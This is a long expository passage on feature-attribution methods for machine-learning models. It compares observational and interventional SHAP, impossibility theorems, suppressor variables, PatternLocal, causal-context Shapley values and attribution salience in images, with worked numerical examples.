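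The dummy axiom in Shapley's original theorem applies to the game v, not to the model f̂, as both papers point out. A feature that the model ignores can therefore still receive a nonzero score. Under the observational version, adding X2 to the empty set changes v from 0 to 0.9x2, so X2 is not a dummy in the game even though it is one in the model.

Rozenfeld adds that, with two features, the observational values are the average of two causal analyses, one in which X1 affects X2 and one in which X2 affects X1. He concludes that the observational version treats correlation as causation and that analysts should avoid it. His argument is a good reason not to read observational values as effects, but it does not apply to reading them as information, as the main defenders of the observational version do.

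### The argument for the observational version

*Shapley explainability on the data manifold* (Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues, 2020) starts from the extrapolation problem that also affects permutation importance. The interventional version of Shapley values mixes feature values from different cases, so it averages over predictions for combinations that cannot occur, such as a ten-year-old with a driving licence.

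They tested how much harm this does using simulated data in which 1% of cases were outliers. Each case had 20 features that were noisy readings of the same hidden value, except that in outliers the first five followed the opposite value. A correct explanation of an outlier should therefore give those five features the largest Shapley values. The detection model made no mistakes, but a quarter of the interventional explanations were wrong at the lowest noise level and two thirds at the highest. Observational explanations were wrong far less often. This setting is especially hard for the interventional version because the model had to detect broken correlations, and combining feature values from different cases also breaks correlations.

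Their other premise is that two models that make the same predictions for every possible case should get the same explanation. If X2 is an exact copy of X1, no data can distinguish the model x1 from the model x2. The interventional version gives all the credit to X1 in the first model and to X2 in the second, while the observational version splits it equally between the two features in both models.

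A developer could use this to hide a model's dependence on a sensitive feature. Frye and colleagues trained a neural network to predict from census data whether a person earned more than $50,000, and retrained it with a penalty for using the person's sex. The two networks made the same prediction for 98.5% of people. Averaged over the data, the interventional value of sex fell to zero in the second network, but the observational values of the two networks were similar.

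Both sides appeal to fairness. Sundararajan and Najmi worry that an observational explanation will make an analyst believe a model uses a forbidden feature when it does not. Frye and colleagues worry that an interventional explanation will hide how other inputs stand in for a forbidden feature. A model's predictions can carry information about sex even when sex is not an input. *Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value* (2023) favors the interventional version for a court case and the observational version for a hospital.

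The observational version is also harder to estimate, because it requires the distribution of the absent features given every set of known ones. Sundararajan and Najmi show that if an analyst uses only exact matches in the data, and no other case shares any of this case's values, every feature gets the same Shapley value whatever the model is. This happens because whichever feature is added first accounts for the whole difference from the average prediction. Smoothing the data avoids this problem, but the values then depend on the amount of smoothing.

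### True to the model or true to the data

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, propose that the choice between the two versions should depend on the analyst's goal. An analyst should use the interventional version, which is "true to the model", to explain a particular model, and the observational version, which is "true to the data", to learn about the world. They support each recommendation with an experiment.

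The first experiment used a logistic regression that predicted loan defaults. Each applicant's features were ranked by Shapley value and set to their means one at a time. The predicted log odds of default fell much faster with the interventional ranking. This follows from the definitions. In a linear model, the interventional value of feature j is β_j(x_j − μ_j), where μ_j is the feature's mean, which is exactly how much the log odds fall when x_j is set to μ_j. The experiment confirms that interventional values describe changes to the model's inputs, but it provides little information about real applicants, who may be unable to change one feature without changing others.

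The second experiment used real measurements of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients and a simulated drug response, which was the sum of 40 of the genes plus noise. Chen and colleagues fitted a lasso, a linear regression that sets many coefficients to zero and tends to pick one gene from a correlated group. Ranking the genes by average observational value found more of the 40 than ranking by interventional value, because observational values give some of the chosen gene's credit to the genes correlated with it.

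The elastic net spreads its coefficients over correlated genes, and its interventional values recovered the true genes about as well as the lasso's observational values did. Fitting it took seconds, while preparing the observational calculation took six hours. The advantage in this experiment therefore came from spreading credit among correlated genes, which an analyst can do through either the model or the explanation.

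Observational values also depend on which features the analyst includes in the explanation. Chen and colleagues predicted five-year mortality for 25,535 people from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference. When they added body mass index to the explanation but not to the model, it received credit and the other features' shares shrank.

### When the model is wrong

Observational Shapley values are "true to the data" only if the model is accurate. If f̂ = f*, the observational version of v(S) is the average outcome among cases that share the known values of the features in S, as in SAGE, so the Shapley values describe how each feature helps predict the outcome. Frye and colleagues derived this limiting case and checked it on survey data about drug use, with ten yes-or-no features. The observational Shapley values of one random forest, averaged over the data, agreed with the gains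 in accuracy from fitting a separate forest for each of the 1,024 sets of features.

For any other model, v(S) differs from the average outcome by E[f̂(X) − f*(X) | X_S = x_S]. Shapley values are linear in v, so

observational values of f̂ = observational values of f* + observational values of the error f̂ − f*

The observational version removes errors at impossible feature combinations, because it never uses predictions there. It keeps the errors at possible ones.

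The drug example shows how misleading these can be. In that example, f* = 5x1 − 3x2, where X1 is severe illness and X2 is the drug, and the two agree in 80% of cases. The drug is uncorrelated with the outcome, so an analyst who removes uncorrelated features before fitting a model would remove it. The best model that uses severity alone is f̂ = 3.2x1 − 0.6, which accounts for 64% of the variance of f*. The table gives the Shapley values for a severely ill patient who takes the drug.

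| Function and version | Severe illness | Drug |
|---|---|---|
| f*, observational | 1.3 | −0.3 |
| f*, interventional | 2.5 | −1.5 |
| f̂, observational | 1.12 | 0.48 |
| f̂, interventional | 1.6 | 0 |

The drug's observational value is 0.48 for f̂ but negative for f*. Treated patients are more often severely ill, so learning that a patient takes the drug raises the expected *prediction*. It never raises the expected *outcome*, which stays at 1 if severity is unknown and falls from 2.6 to 2 if the patient is known to be severely ill. The value of 0.48 therefore correctly describes the model's predictions in this population but has the wrong sign for the data.

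*Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value* disputes Chen and colleagues' labels and argues that observational Shapley values are true to both the model and the data. But it acknowledges that a model of limited complexity may fail to capture the true relations. Observational values then combine the real distribution of the features with an incorrect relation between the features and the outcome.

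Even with a perfect model, observational values give credit to noise features, as Shapley importance does.

### What axioms can settle

SHAP owes much of its authority to Shapley's theorem that only one rule for dividing a game's total among its players satisfies four axioms: the shares add up to the total, players that contribute nothing get zero, players with equal contributions get equal shares, and a player's share in the sum of two games is the sum of its shares in each. The theorem takes the value function v as given, and both versions of SHAP satisfy the axioms for their own v, so the theorem is no reason to prefer either version. Sundararajan and Najmi list several other versions in use and conclude that having so many makes the uniqueness result "meaningless" for explaining models.

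They propose stating the axioms for f̂ instead, and they prove a uniqueness result for a version that replaces absent features with the values of one reference case. The analyst has to choose the reference case, and the resulting importance scores depend on that choice.

*Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* (2022) instead changes the axioms, stating them for the model and the density of the features together. A feature is then required to get zero credit only if neither the model nor the density changes with it. In the running example the density changes with x2, so the observational version can credit X2 without violating this axiom.

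Researchers also disagree about the symmetry axiom. Suppose f̂ = x1 + x2, where each feature is 1 or 2 and X1 is 2 more often than X2. When both features equal 2, SHAP gives X1 less credit than X2. Sundararajan and Najmi count this as a violation, because f̂ treats the features alike. Janzing and colleagues consider it correct, because the value of X2 is further from its average and so explains more of the difference from the average prediction. Axioms can make this disagreement precise, but people who want different comparisons will accept different axioms. *Towards trustable SHAP scores* (2024) proposes further properties that v should have, but deciding whether to accept them again requires choosing a comparison.

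### The impossibility theorems

The interventional version satisfies the dummy axiom, but its values can still be a poor guide to how the model behaves. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, consider an analyst who wants to know how the prediction would change if one feature moved a little. An applicant might ask, for example, whether a higher or a lower value would improve the chance of a loan. The theorem has four conditions:

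- The attributions add up to the difference between the prediction and the average prediction.
- If the model is a sum of functions of single features, each feature's attribution depends only on its own function and distribution.
- The feature sometimes takes values outside the neighbourhood that the analyst is asking about.
- The class of possible models is rich enough to combine any behaviour of interest inside the neighbourhood with straight-line pieces outside it, as moderately large neural networks can.

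Under these conditions, no test based on the attributions can be guaranteed to do better than random guessing at telling any two local behaviours apart. A test's guaranteed rate of correct detections never exceeds its worst-case rate of false alarms.

Two models with one feature show why. Let X be uniform between −1 and 1, and take a case with x = 0.5. The model f(x) = x predicts 0.5 and has an average prediction of 0, so the attribution is 0.5. Now let g(x) = 1 − x when x is at least 0, and 1 + 3x when x is negative. This model also predicts 0.5 and has an average prediction of 0, so the attribution is again 0.5. But at x = 0.5 the slope of f is 1 and the slope of g is −1. The attribution compares the prediction with the average over the whole range of X, so it doesn't give the slope the analyst asked about.

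The theorem covers interventional SHAP and integrated gradients, a method that adds up the model's slopes along a path from a reference case. It does not cover observational SHAP, which fails the second condition by crediting X2 in the model f̂ = x1. Bilodeau and colleagues expect a similar result for observational SHAP but leave the proof to future work.

This is a worst-case result, and it does not apply to linear models, whose behaviour SHAP recovers exactly. To test the methods in practice, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of five tabular and three image data sets. They tested whether each method could tell if raising a feature would raise the output, and if the output was sensitive to the feature. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost every test. Simple slopes sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but no method did well on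 images.

They recommend testing the model directly by repeatedly changing the feature and recomputing the prediction. For ten features and a model whose output cannot change too steeply, about 20,000 evaluations would detect a meaningful sensitivity without false alarms more than 90% of the time. This shows how the fitted model f̂ behaves, not how the true regression function f* does.

### Replies and current positions

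*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) responds that failure on complex functions is unsurprising. It proves that attributions to single features also fail for very simple functions with one group of correlated features, and that attributions to groups can succeed. In *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) call an explanation informative if it narrows the functions still possible, for someone who already knows the prediction, to a less complex class, where complexity means the ability to fit random noise. SHAP meets this definition for shallow decision trees but not for trees of unlimited depth. They suggest that developers disclose how simple or stable the model is, or supply explanations that hold for a whole region around the case.

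*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no ranking of collinear features can be faithful, stable and complete at once. When ρ = 0.99 in the running example, the models x1 and x2 predict almost equally well. A faithful ranking puts X1 first for one model and X2 first for the other, so it cannot be stable across both. Declaring the two features tied makes the ranking stable but incomplete.

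Researchers still don't agree on which version of SHAP is standard. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) describes the observational version as standard, and *shapr* (2025), a paper on software for computing that version, warns that ignoring strong dependence leads to misleading conclusions. But Gnasso notes that recent releases of TreeSHAP, the widely used implementation for tree models, use the interventional version by default. An analyst who accepts each package's default could therefore get different explanations of the same prediction.

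Gnasso holds that the two versions estimate different quantities and that neither is preferable in general. Raskutti and colleagues likewise reject a universally correct definition of importance. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) therefore recommends that analysts report the value function, the reference and the distribution along with the scores. In *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026) go further and want to replace SHAP in high-stakes uses with methods based on formal logic. The blog post *Should we stop interpreting ML models because XAI methods are imperfect?* calls such demands "explainability perfectionism" and treats the criticisms mainly as guidance for research. That defence works best when a score is known to measure what the analyst wants to know, such as how far a linear model's output would move if one input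 returned to its average.

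## Suppressor variables and the dispute over correct explanations

A suppressor is a feature that is independent of the outcome but improves predictions by removing irrelevant variation from another feature. Suppose a blood marker rises with a disease, and its normal level differs between men and women, who get the disease equally often. A model given a patient's sex can subtract the normal level for that sex and so diagnose the disease more accurately. Most importance scores computed from this model will be nonzero for sex, and a clinician may conclude that one sex is at greater risk. Wilming, Budding and colleagues (2023), in *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables*, use this example to argue that no feature should count as important unless it is statistically associated with the outcome. Under Verdinelli and Wasserman's axiom, however, sex must have positive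 importance, because the regression function depends on it.

### An example with two features

Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, build their case on a small classification problem, Example A. The label Y is 1 or −1 with equal probability, and the features are

X1 = Y + H1

X2 = H2

H1 and H2 are normal disturbances with mean zero, independent of the label Y but correlated with each other. Their variances are 0.8 and 0.5, and their correlation is 0.8. X2 contains only disturbance, so it is independent of Y.

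X2 is useful because it reveals part of the disturbance in X1. The covariance of H1 and H2 is 0.8 × √(0.8 × 0.5) = 0.506, so the best prediction of H1 from X2 is (0.506/0.5)X2 = 1.012X2. Subtracting this from X1 leaves

R = X1 − 1.012X2 = Y + (H1 − 1.012H2)

The remaining disturbance, in brackets, has variance 0.8 × (1 − 0.8²) = 0.288 and is independent of X2. Once R is known, X2 therefore has nothing to add about Y, and f* depends on the features only through R. Comparing the normal densities centred on 1 and −1 gives

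f*(x1, x2) = tanh((x1 − 1.012x2)/0.288)

where tanh is an S-shaped function that rises from −1 to 1.

The best classifier predicts 1 whenever x1 − 1.012x2 is positive. Scaled so that their squares add up to 1, the weights are 0.703 for X1 and −0.711 for X2. X2 is unrelated to the label but has the slightly larger weight in absolute value. This comparison depends on the features' units. Per standard deviation of each feature, the weights are 0.94 for X1 and −0.50 for X2.

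X2 is a signal feature, since f* changes with it when X1 is held fixed. At x1 = 0.5, for example, raising x2 from 0 to 1 lowers the probability that Y = 1 from 97% to 3%. A classifier that uses only X2 is wrong in 50% of cases, one that uses only X1 is wrong in 13%, and one that uses both is wrong in 3%.

Causal researchers call X1 a collider because two separate influences, the label and the disturbance, affect it. Among cases with the same X1, a high disturbance makes a high label less likely, because the disturbance already accounts for the value of X1. Conditioning on a collider creates an association between its causes that does not exist in the whole population. This is called collider bias, although the association is real among those cases and using it improves the model's predictions.

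### How the scores treat the suppressor

In the population, X2 has a standalone predictive value of 0, a LOCO of 0.28 and a Shapley importance of 0.14. The corresponding values for X1 are 0.62, 0.91 and 0.76.

Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, derived formulas for many other methods, applied to the linear rule 0.703x1 − 0.711x2 rather than to f*. The table gives the results for the variances and correlation above.

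| Method | X1 | X2 |
|---|---|---|
| Weight, or slope of the model's output | 0.70 | −0.71 |
| Slope of the partial dependence curve | 0.70 | −0.71 |
| Permutation importance | 1.91 | 0.51 |
| Rise in squared error when the feature's weight is set to zero | 1.02 | 0.25 |
| Covariance of the feature with the model's output | 0.91 | 0 |

(Their printed formula gives 0.20 instead of 0.91 in the last row, because it leaves out the variance of the label.)

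Both versions of SHAP also give X2 non-zero values. So does LIME, which explains a prediction by fitting a linear model to the original model's outputs around one case. Counterfactual methods, which search for the smallest change to a case that would reverse the prediction, change X2 as well as X1.

The methods that give X2 a score of zero measure how the model's output varies with one feature while the others vary along with it. They include the covariance in the last row, the marginal association function, and that function's standard deviation, known as FIRM. Wilming and colleagues also found a form of Shapley importance that gives X2 zero, but it reuses the weights of the two-feature model for every smaller set of features. Using the best predictor for each set instead gives X2 the 0.14 above.

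### The argument from purposes

Haufe and colleagues conclude that popular attribution methods are unfit for the uses people make of them. Their argument has three premises:

1. People use feature attributions to check and correct models and data, to make scientific discoveries, and to find out what to change in order to improve an outcome.
2. In all these uses, they take a feature's importance as a sign that it is associated with the outcome. A method can therefore serve these purposes only if non-zero importance always indicates such an association. This is the statistical association property.
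3. Popular methods give importance to suppressors, so they lack the property.

The argument depends mostly on the second premise, which they defend for each purpose in turn. A radiologist may reject a model that works well after seeing that it relies on tissue unrelated to cancer. A scientist may design a follow-up experiment around a gene that has nothing to do with the disease. Someone who wants to improve the outcome may waste effort on a suppressor. In Example A, changing X2 alone would change the model's prediction but not Y.

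In their most surprising example, a protected attribute, such as sex or race, has a high score in a hiring model. The score may mean that the model uses the attribute to remove that attribute's influence from the other features. Suppose X2 is the attribute in Example A. The best model's output is then independent of X2, because R is. If a regulator ordered the attribute removed, the new model would have to rely on X1 alone, which has a correlation of 0.53 with X2. Its predictions would depend on the attribute, and it would make about four times as many errors.

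Haufe and colleagues call the property necessary but not sufficient. It is easy to satisfy, since a method that gives every feature zero importance has it. A method that gives high scores to proxies, such as nicotine stains as a predictor of lung cancer, also has it. The property does not prevent mistakes about interventions either, because a symptom is associated with its disease even though treating the symptom may not cure the disease.

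### Faithfulness tests and simple models

Developers often validate attribution methods with faithfulness tests. They remove or scramble the method's top-ranked features and count a large drop in accuracy as evidence that the ranking is correct. In Example A, shuffling X2 raises the best classifier's error rate from 3% to 19%, so a method that ranks X2 highly does well on the test. Haufe and colleagues object that the test fails in the same way as the methods it is meant to check. It shows that the model relies on X2 but not why, so it is a mistake to treat the result as evidence that X2 is associated with the outcome.

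They are equally critical of the advice to replace opaque models with simple, readable ones. The best classifier in Example A is a linear rule with two weights, and no linear rule that leaves out X2 is as accurate. A reader still cannot tell from these weights what X2 does. The rule x1 − x2 would also be best if X1 were Y plus noise and X2 were −Y plus independent noise of the same variance, in which case X2 would be as informative as X1. To distinguish the two situations, the reader needs to know how the features are distributed. Simplicity still helps somewhat, since, as Haufe and colleagues grant, a model with few features leaves fewer to investigate.

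They do not accept expert opinion as a sufficient test either, because experts would reject a correct explanation if the model used a real pattern that no expert knew about. They also cite a study in which people accepted an AI system's recommendations whether or not these were correct.

### Objections to the association criterion

Haufe and colleagues mention one purpose that does not fit the criterion, which is finding the features a model uses so that a developer can discard the rest. Discarding X2 because it has no association with the label would raise the error rate from 3% to 13%, so a positive score for X2 is correct for this purpose. When there is a suppressor, no score can satisfy both the association property and Verdinelli and Wasserman's axiom, because the first requires a zero and the second forbids it.

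The criterion also conflicts with scientific discovery as they describe it. Their example is a disease that depends on a complex interaction between unknown genetic factors, which a model could detect although classical analysis might miss it. In the extreme case, the outcome is the XOR of two fair coin flips. Neither flip is associated with the outcome on its own, so under the association property neither may receive any importance. A method that obeyed this property would miss the kind of discovery that attracts these scientists to machine learning.

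In the benchmark paper, Wilming and colleagues set aside cases where associations cancel exactly as "rather irrelevant in practice". This is reasonable for most observational data, since a small imbalance in one flip gives the other a marginal association. But experimenters often assign treatments with equal probability, which creates the balance by design. An association close to zero can also be too weak to detect. Wilming and colleagues acknowledge a related difficulty with images, where objects of every class can appear in the same places and the information may lie only in the dependencies between pixels.

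A criterion based on exact independence is also fragile in the other direction. Suppose X2 in Example A contained a tiny part of the label, say 0.001Y. It would then be associated with the outcome, and the property would no longer limit the importance a method could give it. Its weight would still be about −0.71, almost entirely because it removes disturbance, and a reader could misunderstand the weight just as badly as before. Wilming and colleagues discuss such mixed cases and say the correct importance is unclear, except that it is not zero.

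XOR also shows why no criterion based on data alone can determine which explanation is correct. Suppose X1 and X2 are fair coin flips that cause Y, which is 1 when exactly one of them is 1. In a second process, Y and X2 are the fair flips, and X1 is 1 when exactly one of Y and X2 is 1. X2 is then a suppressor that obscures the label's effect on X1. Both processes produce the same joint distribution, with four equally likely combinations of values, but changing X2 would change Y only in the first. A scientist looking for causes would therefore want X2 to score high in the first process and zero in the second, and only causal knowledge can tell the two apart.

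### Pattern and PatternLocal

Haufe and co-workers proposed the earliest remedy, Pattern, in 2014. It replaces each weight in a linear model with the covariance between the feature and the model's output. In Example A, the covariance of X2 with R is 0.506 − 1.012 × 0.5 = 0, so Pattern gives the suppressor a score of zero. Pattern's scores describe how strongly each feature reflects what the model has extracted, rather than how to extract the label from the features, which is what the weights describe.

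Wilming and colleagues tested Pattern and other methods on artificial 8 × 8 images. The label affected pixels in the upper left and lower left corners, and an unrelated disturbance affected the upper left and upper right. They fitted linear classifiers to 100 data sets of 1,000 images each. When the signal was strong, Pattern and FIRM separated the label's pixels from the others almost perfectly. LIME and permutation importance did only a little better than chance. Permutation importance scored the upper right corner, which only the disturbance affected, higher than the lower left, which only the label affected.

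The benchmark favours Pattern by construction, because it defines the correct pixels as those associated with the label, and covariance measures that association directly. If it had defined them as the pixels the best classifier needs, they would have included the upper right corner. The results are still a useful warning against assuming that a heat map shows which pixels are associated with the label.

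Pattern also has the usual limits of a marginal measure. In the running example, where f* = x1 and ρ = 0.9, the noise feature X2 has a covariance of 0.9 with the output, so Pattern gives this proxy nearly full credit. In XOR, both covariances are zero, so Pattern gives neither feature any credit, although the output depends on both.

Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025), in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, extend the idea to single predictions of nonlinear models. Their method, PatternLocal, has three steps:

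1. Fit a linear model to the original model's outputs around the case, as LIME does.
2. Compute this linear model's output for the real training cases, giving more weight to those near the case.
3. Replace each feature's weight with its weighted covariance with that output, divided by the output's variance plus a penalty that stabilises the estimate.

Their small example combines XOR with a suppressor. The variables s1, s2 and d are independent and normal, and the features are x1 = s1 + d, x2 = s2 − d and x3 = d. The label is the sign of s1s2, which a model can recover exactly from (x1 − x3)(x2 + x3). The slopes of this function satisfy w3 = w2 − w1, so w3 is usually not zero and LIME assigns x3 a nonzero importance. The covariance of x3 with the linear output is the variance of d times (w1 − w2 + w3), so it is always zero.

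This calculation uses covariances from the whole population. Gjølbye and colleagues state the result for any local weighting, but it holds only if the neighbourhood is wide enough to include nearly all the data. In a very small neighbourhood, the weighting itself makes the features almost uncorrelated with equal variances, so PatternLocal returns weights proportional to those it started from, including the suppressor's. A wider neighbourhood therefore helps remove the suppressor but makes the explanation less specific to the individual case.

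In the same example, x1 and x2 are also individually independent of the label. The association property would give all three features zero importance, but PatternLocal assigns importance to x1 and x2. This is more sensible, but it means the method follows a different criterion from the one used to justify it.

The benchmark results are mixed. On 64 × 64 images containing simple block shapes, PatternLocal generally located the shapes better than the other methods when the label depended on an XOR of two shapes or when the shapes moved and rotated. When the shapes moved against smooth, correlated noise, simple edge-detection filters, which don't use the model, did as well as PatternLocal or better. A second test used brain scans with artificial lesions. The table shows the average distance the importance would have to move to match the true lesions, so lower values are better.

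| Method | All importance | Only importance above 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| PatternLocal | 0.166 | 0.102 |
| LIME | 0.171 | 0.196 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.101 | 0.166 |
| Laplace edge filter | 0.131 | 0.185 |

PatternLocal was best only when the researchers kept the highest scores and discarded the rest, which they consider closer to how people use such maps. Even then, 83% of its remaining importance fell outside the lesions, compared with 54% for integrated gradients, whose results varied far more between scans. The researchers also chose the settings for PatternLocal and LIME by comparing explanations with the true maps of validation images. Analysts with real scans have no true maps for tuning, so PatternLocal may do worse in practice.

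### Causal-context Shapley values

Martin and Haufe (2026) concede in *cc-Shapley* that looking at one feature at a time is not enough. (Their example is the product of two fair coin flips. They code the flips as 0 and 1, but the example only works if they are coded as −1 and 1. XOR would also work as an example.) They use causal knowledge to try to consider features together without giving credit to suppressors.

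Their main example is a patient who eats breakfast before a blood test for diabetes. The glucose reading is

G = 85 + 0.4C + 40Y + U

where C is the amount of carbohydrate in the breakfast in grams, Y is 1 if the patient has diabetes and 0 otherwise, and U is independent noise with a standard deviation of 10. In the population, 15% have diabetes, and C averages 60 with a standard deviation of 25. Breakfast is independent of diabetes, and glucose is a collider.

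Two patients who both have a reading of 130 each have an 18% probability of diabetes, based on the reading alone. If one ate only 20 grams of carbohydrate at breakfast, the meal explains little of the reading and that patient's probability rises to 99%, whereas if the other ate 100 grams, the meal explains all of it and the probability falls to less than 0.1%. Ordinary Shapley values therefore give a large breakfast a negative value. This is correct for comparing patients with the same reading, but it would be wrong to conclude that a large breakfast protects against diabetes.

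An ordinary Shapley value averages the changes in the expected outcome when feature j becomes known in addition to a set of features S, the context:

E[Y | X_j, X_S] − E[Y | X_S]

Martin and Haufe replace observation of the context with intervention:

E[Y | X_j, do(X_S)] − E[Y | do(X_S)]

The feature of interest is still only observed. To evaluate breakfast (C) in the context of glucose, we imagine that someone sets the glucose value to 130. This value no longer reflects the breakfast or the disease, so knowing the breakfast doesn't help predict diabetes, and C gets zero importance. To evaluate glucose in the context of breakfast, we imagine that someone decides what the patient eats. Glucose still reflects the disease, and knowing the breakfast still makes the reading more informative, so this benefit counts towards the importance of glucose.

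| Breakfast | Shapley, glucose | Shapley, breakfast | Causal-context, glucose | Causal-context, breakfast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 grams | 0.44 | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0 |
| 100 grams | −0.06 | −0.09 | −0.06 | 0 |

For the first patient, the ordinary values add up to 0.84, the difference between the prediction of 0.99 and the population average of 0.15. The causal-context values add up to only 0.44, so they violate one of Shapley's four axioms, which requires the shares to account for the whole prediction.

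Do-Shapley, an earlier causal version of Shapley values, also intervenes on the feature of interest. In this example it gives glucose a value of zero too, because changing a glucose reading does not change whether the patient has diabetes. Martin and Haufe observe the feature instead, so their method keeps features that the outcome causes. Their values therefore measure a kind of association and should not be read as effects. They also find that another causal version, which explains the model's output instead of the outcome, still gives a large breakfast a negative value.

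They prove that a feature gets zero importance if the causal graph, a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its effect, contains no path that could create an association between the feature and the outcome. The method can therefore distinguish the two XOR processes, which the data alone could not. When x1 = 1 and x2 = 0, X2 gets 0.25 if the flips cause the outcome and zero if X2 scrambles the label. But X2 is independent of the outcome in the first process, so the method gives importance to a feature that has no association with the outcome. The proof establishes the association property only for graphs in which every open path produces a dependence, and XOR is an exception.

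A second simulated example uses body mass index, blood glucose and average blood sugar as features. In the ordinary Shapley values, a high body mass index appeared to go with a lower risk of diabetes, although on its own it goes with a higher one. Both blood measurements are colliders, and the causal-context values restored the positive relation. Martin and Haufe also applied the method to real measurements of eight proteins, for which biologists have a causal graph. For two proteins, ordinary Shapley values differed from each protein's pattern on its own, while the causal-context values stayed closer to it. This is weak evidence that the new values are correct, because the one-feature pattern is an incomplete standard.

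The method requires the causal graph, which analysts seldom know, and assumes that no hidden variable affects several of the measured ones. It also needs two fitted models for every feature and every context, so in its present form it does not scale to many features. Each feature must mean the same thing in every case, which rules out raw images, where the same pixel may show an eye in one picture and grass in another.

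### Salience in images

An attribution may also highlight something uninformative for reasons other than suppression. A well-known 2019 study used layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes a network's output backwards through its layers and divides it among the inputs. LRP highlighted a photographer's watermark on pictures of horses, where the watermark was more common, and the researchers took this as evidence that the network had learned to rely on it. In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) tested whether that inference is sound.

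They used 4,800 pictures of cats and 4,800 of dogs and made three versions of the data. In the confounded version, 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats had a translucent watermark. In the balanced version, half of the dogs and half of the cats had one, so the watermark carried no information about the animal. The third version had no watermarks. They trained 25 convolutional networks on each version and tested them on all three. The table shows the probability that a network ranks a random dog picture above a random cat picture.

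| Training data | Confounded test | Balanced test | Test without watermarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confounded | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| Balanced | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| No watermarks | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.90 |

The networks trained on confounded data had learned to use the watermark, since they did much worse when it stopped being informative. If attributions reflect what a network has learned, the watermark should get far more importance in these networks than in those trained on balanced data.

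Clark and colleagues applied five attribution methods to every test picture, with and without the watermark, and divided the average importance of the watermark's area by the average for the whole picture. This ratio was about 1 without the watermark and about 2 with it, whichever data the network was trained on. The presence of the watermark explained between 45% and 67% of the variation in the ratio, depending on the method. Whether the training data were confounded or balanced explained only 2% to 3%. An edge-detection filter, which uses only the picture and not the network, gave results similar to those of the attribution methods.

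They then reversed the colour coding, so that high numbers stood for dark pixels. The pictures contained the same information and the networks were about as accurate as before, but for gradient SHAP and one version of LRP, the watermark now lowered the importance of the area it covered. This is partly due to how importance is calculated. Integrated gradients, for example, multiplies a pixel's average slope by the pixel's distance from a reference value. If the reference is zero, as it often is, a pixel coded as zero gets no importance however the network uses it.

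A second experiment changed the brightness of 30,000 pictures of animals and vehicles. When networks were trained on data where brightness helped predict the class, their scores fell from 0.97 to 0.64 once that relationship was removed. But for four of the five methods, the share of importance given to lightness depended mainly on how bright the test picture was, and hardly on the training data. The exception, deconvolution, raised the importance of lightness in altered pictures only for networks that had learned to use brightness to predict the class.

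Clark and colleagues conclude that visual salience, such as brightness and sharp edges, drives these attributions more than task information does. Their strongest evidence is the comparison between confounded and balanced training, where the methods barely distinguished a network that had learned the shortcut from one that had not. The high importance of the watermark in networks that had never seen one is harder to interpret. Those networks became less accurate when watermarks appeared, so the watermark affected their outputs and some of its importance may have been deserved. Training without watermarks explained up to 33% of the variation in some comparisons, and Clark and colleagues do not rule out that novelty contributes. They tested one type of network and used the attribution methods' default settings.

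### The demand for formal criteria

Haufe and colleagues attribute all these failures to the way researchers develop explanation methods. A typical paper introduces an algorithm and shows examples where the result looks right, without first defining a right result. Haufe and colleagues cite LIME as an example. Its inventors never specified which features it should highlight, so the algorithm itself became the definition of importance.

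They would reverse the order. Developers would first find out what the users of an explanation need to know and state that need as a formal problem. Developers would then design a method, analyse it mathematically and test it on artificial data with known answers. Improvements such as greater stability would come last.

Their best example is recourse, the advice a bank might give a rejected loan applicant. Other researchers had defined the problem as finding the smallest set of actions that would change the model's decision, given a causal model of how the applicant's circumstances affect one another. This definition made it possible to prove that a general solution requires perfect knowledge of the causal model, which observational data cannot supply. Researchers could then look for methods that work with partial knowledge.

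A formal criterion still depends on a judgement about what users need, and Haufe and colleagues acknowledge that no proof can validate that judgement. They recommend that experts from several disciplines agree on it, and they accept that different users will need different criteria.

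## Importance scores as scientific evidence

Scientists have traditionally learned from a model by examining its parts. In Newton's law of gravitation, each symbol stands for something in the world, such as the mass of a planet. Freiesleben and colleagues call such a model elementwise representational. Their one-feature linear model of pupils' mathematics grades is another example, because its slope and intercept both have a meaning. The intercept, 10.46, is the expected mathematics grade of a pupil with an average grade in Portuguese.

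Large neural networks don't usually have such parts. One unit in a well-studied image network responds to cats' heads, car bodies and bees. Freiesleben and colleagues therefore interpret the model as a whole. A network trained under squared error estimates f*, so a scientist can use it to study any question that could be answered from f* and the distribution of the features.

They distinguish this use from an audit. An auditor distrusts the model, checks it against known facts or legal norms, and may want to know how it handles absurd inputs. A scientist who wants to learn from the model has to trust it, and should ask only about inputs that can occur. They advise several rounds of auditing before drawing scientific conclusions.

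### From a question to an estimate

Their procedure has five steps, which they illustrate with the pupils' grades.

1. State the question as a quantity. The researcher asks how the expected mathematics grade Y varies with the Portuguese grade X_p, which is E[Y | X_p].
2. Check that f* and the distribution of the features determine the answer. They do here, because E[Y | X_p] = E[f*(X) | X_p].
3. Find a calculation that gives the right answer for f* and nearly the right answer for any function close to f*. In this case, it is the average prediction among pupils with the same Portuguese grade.
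4. Estimate the result from data. Few pupils share each grade, so the researcher adds six copies of the data with the Portuguese grade shifted by up to three points either way.
5. Quantify the uncertainty from both the finite data and the fitted model.

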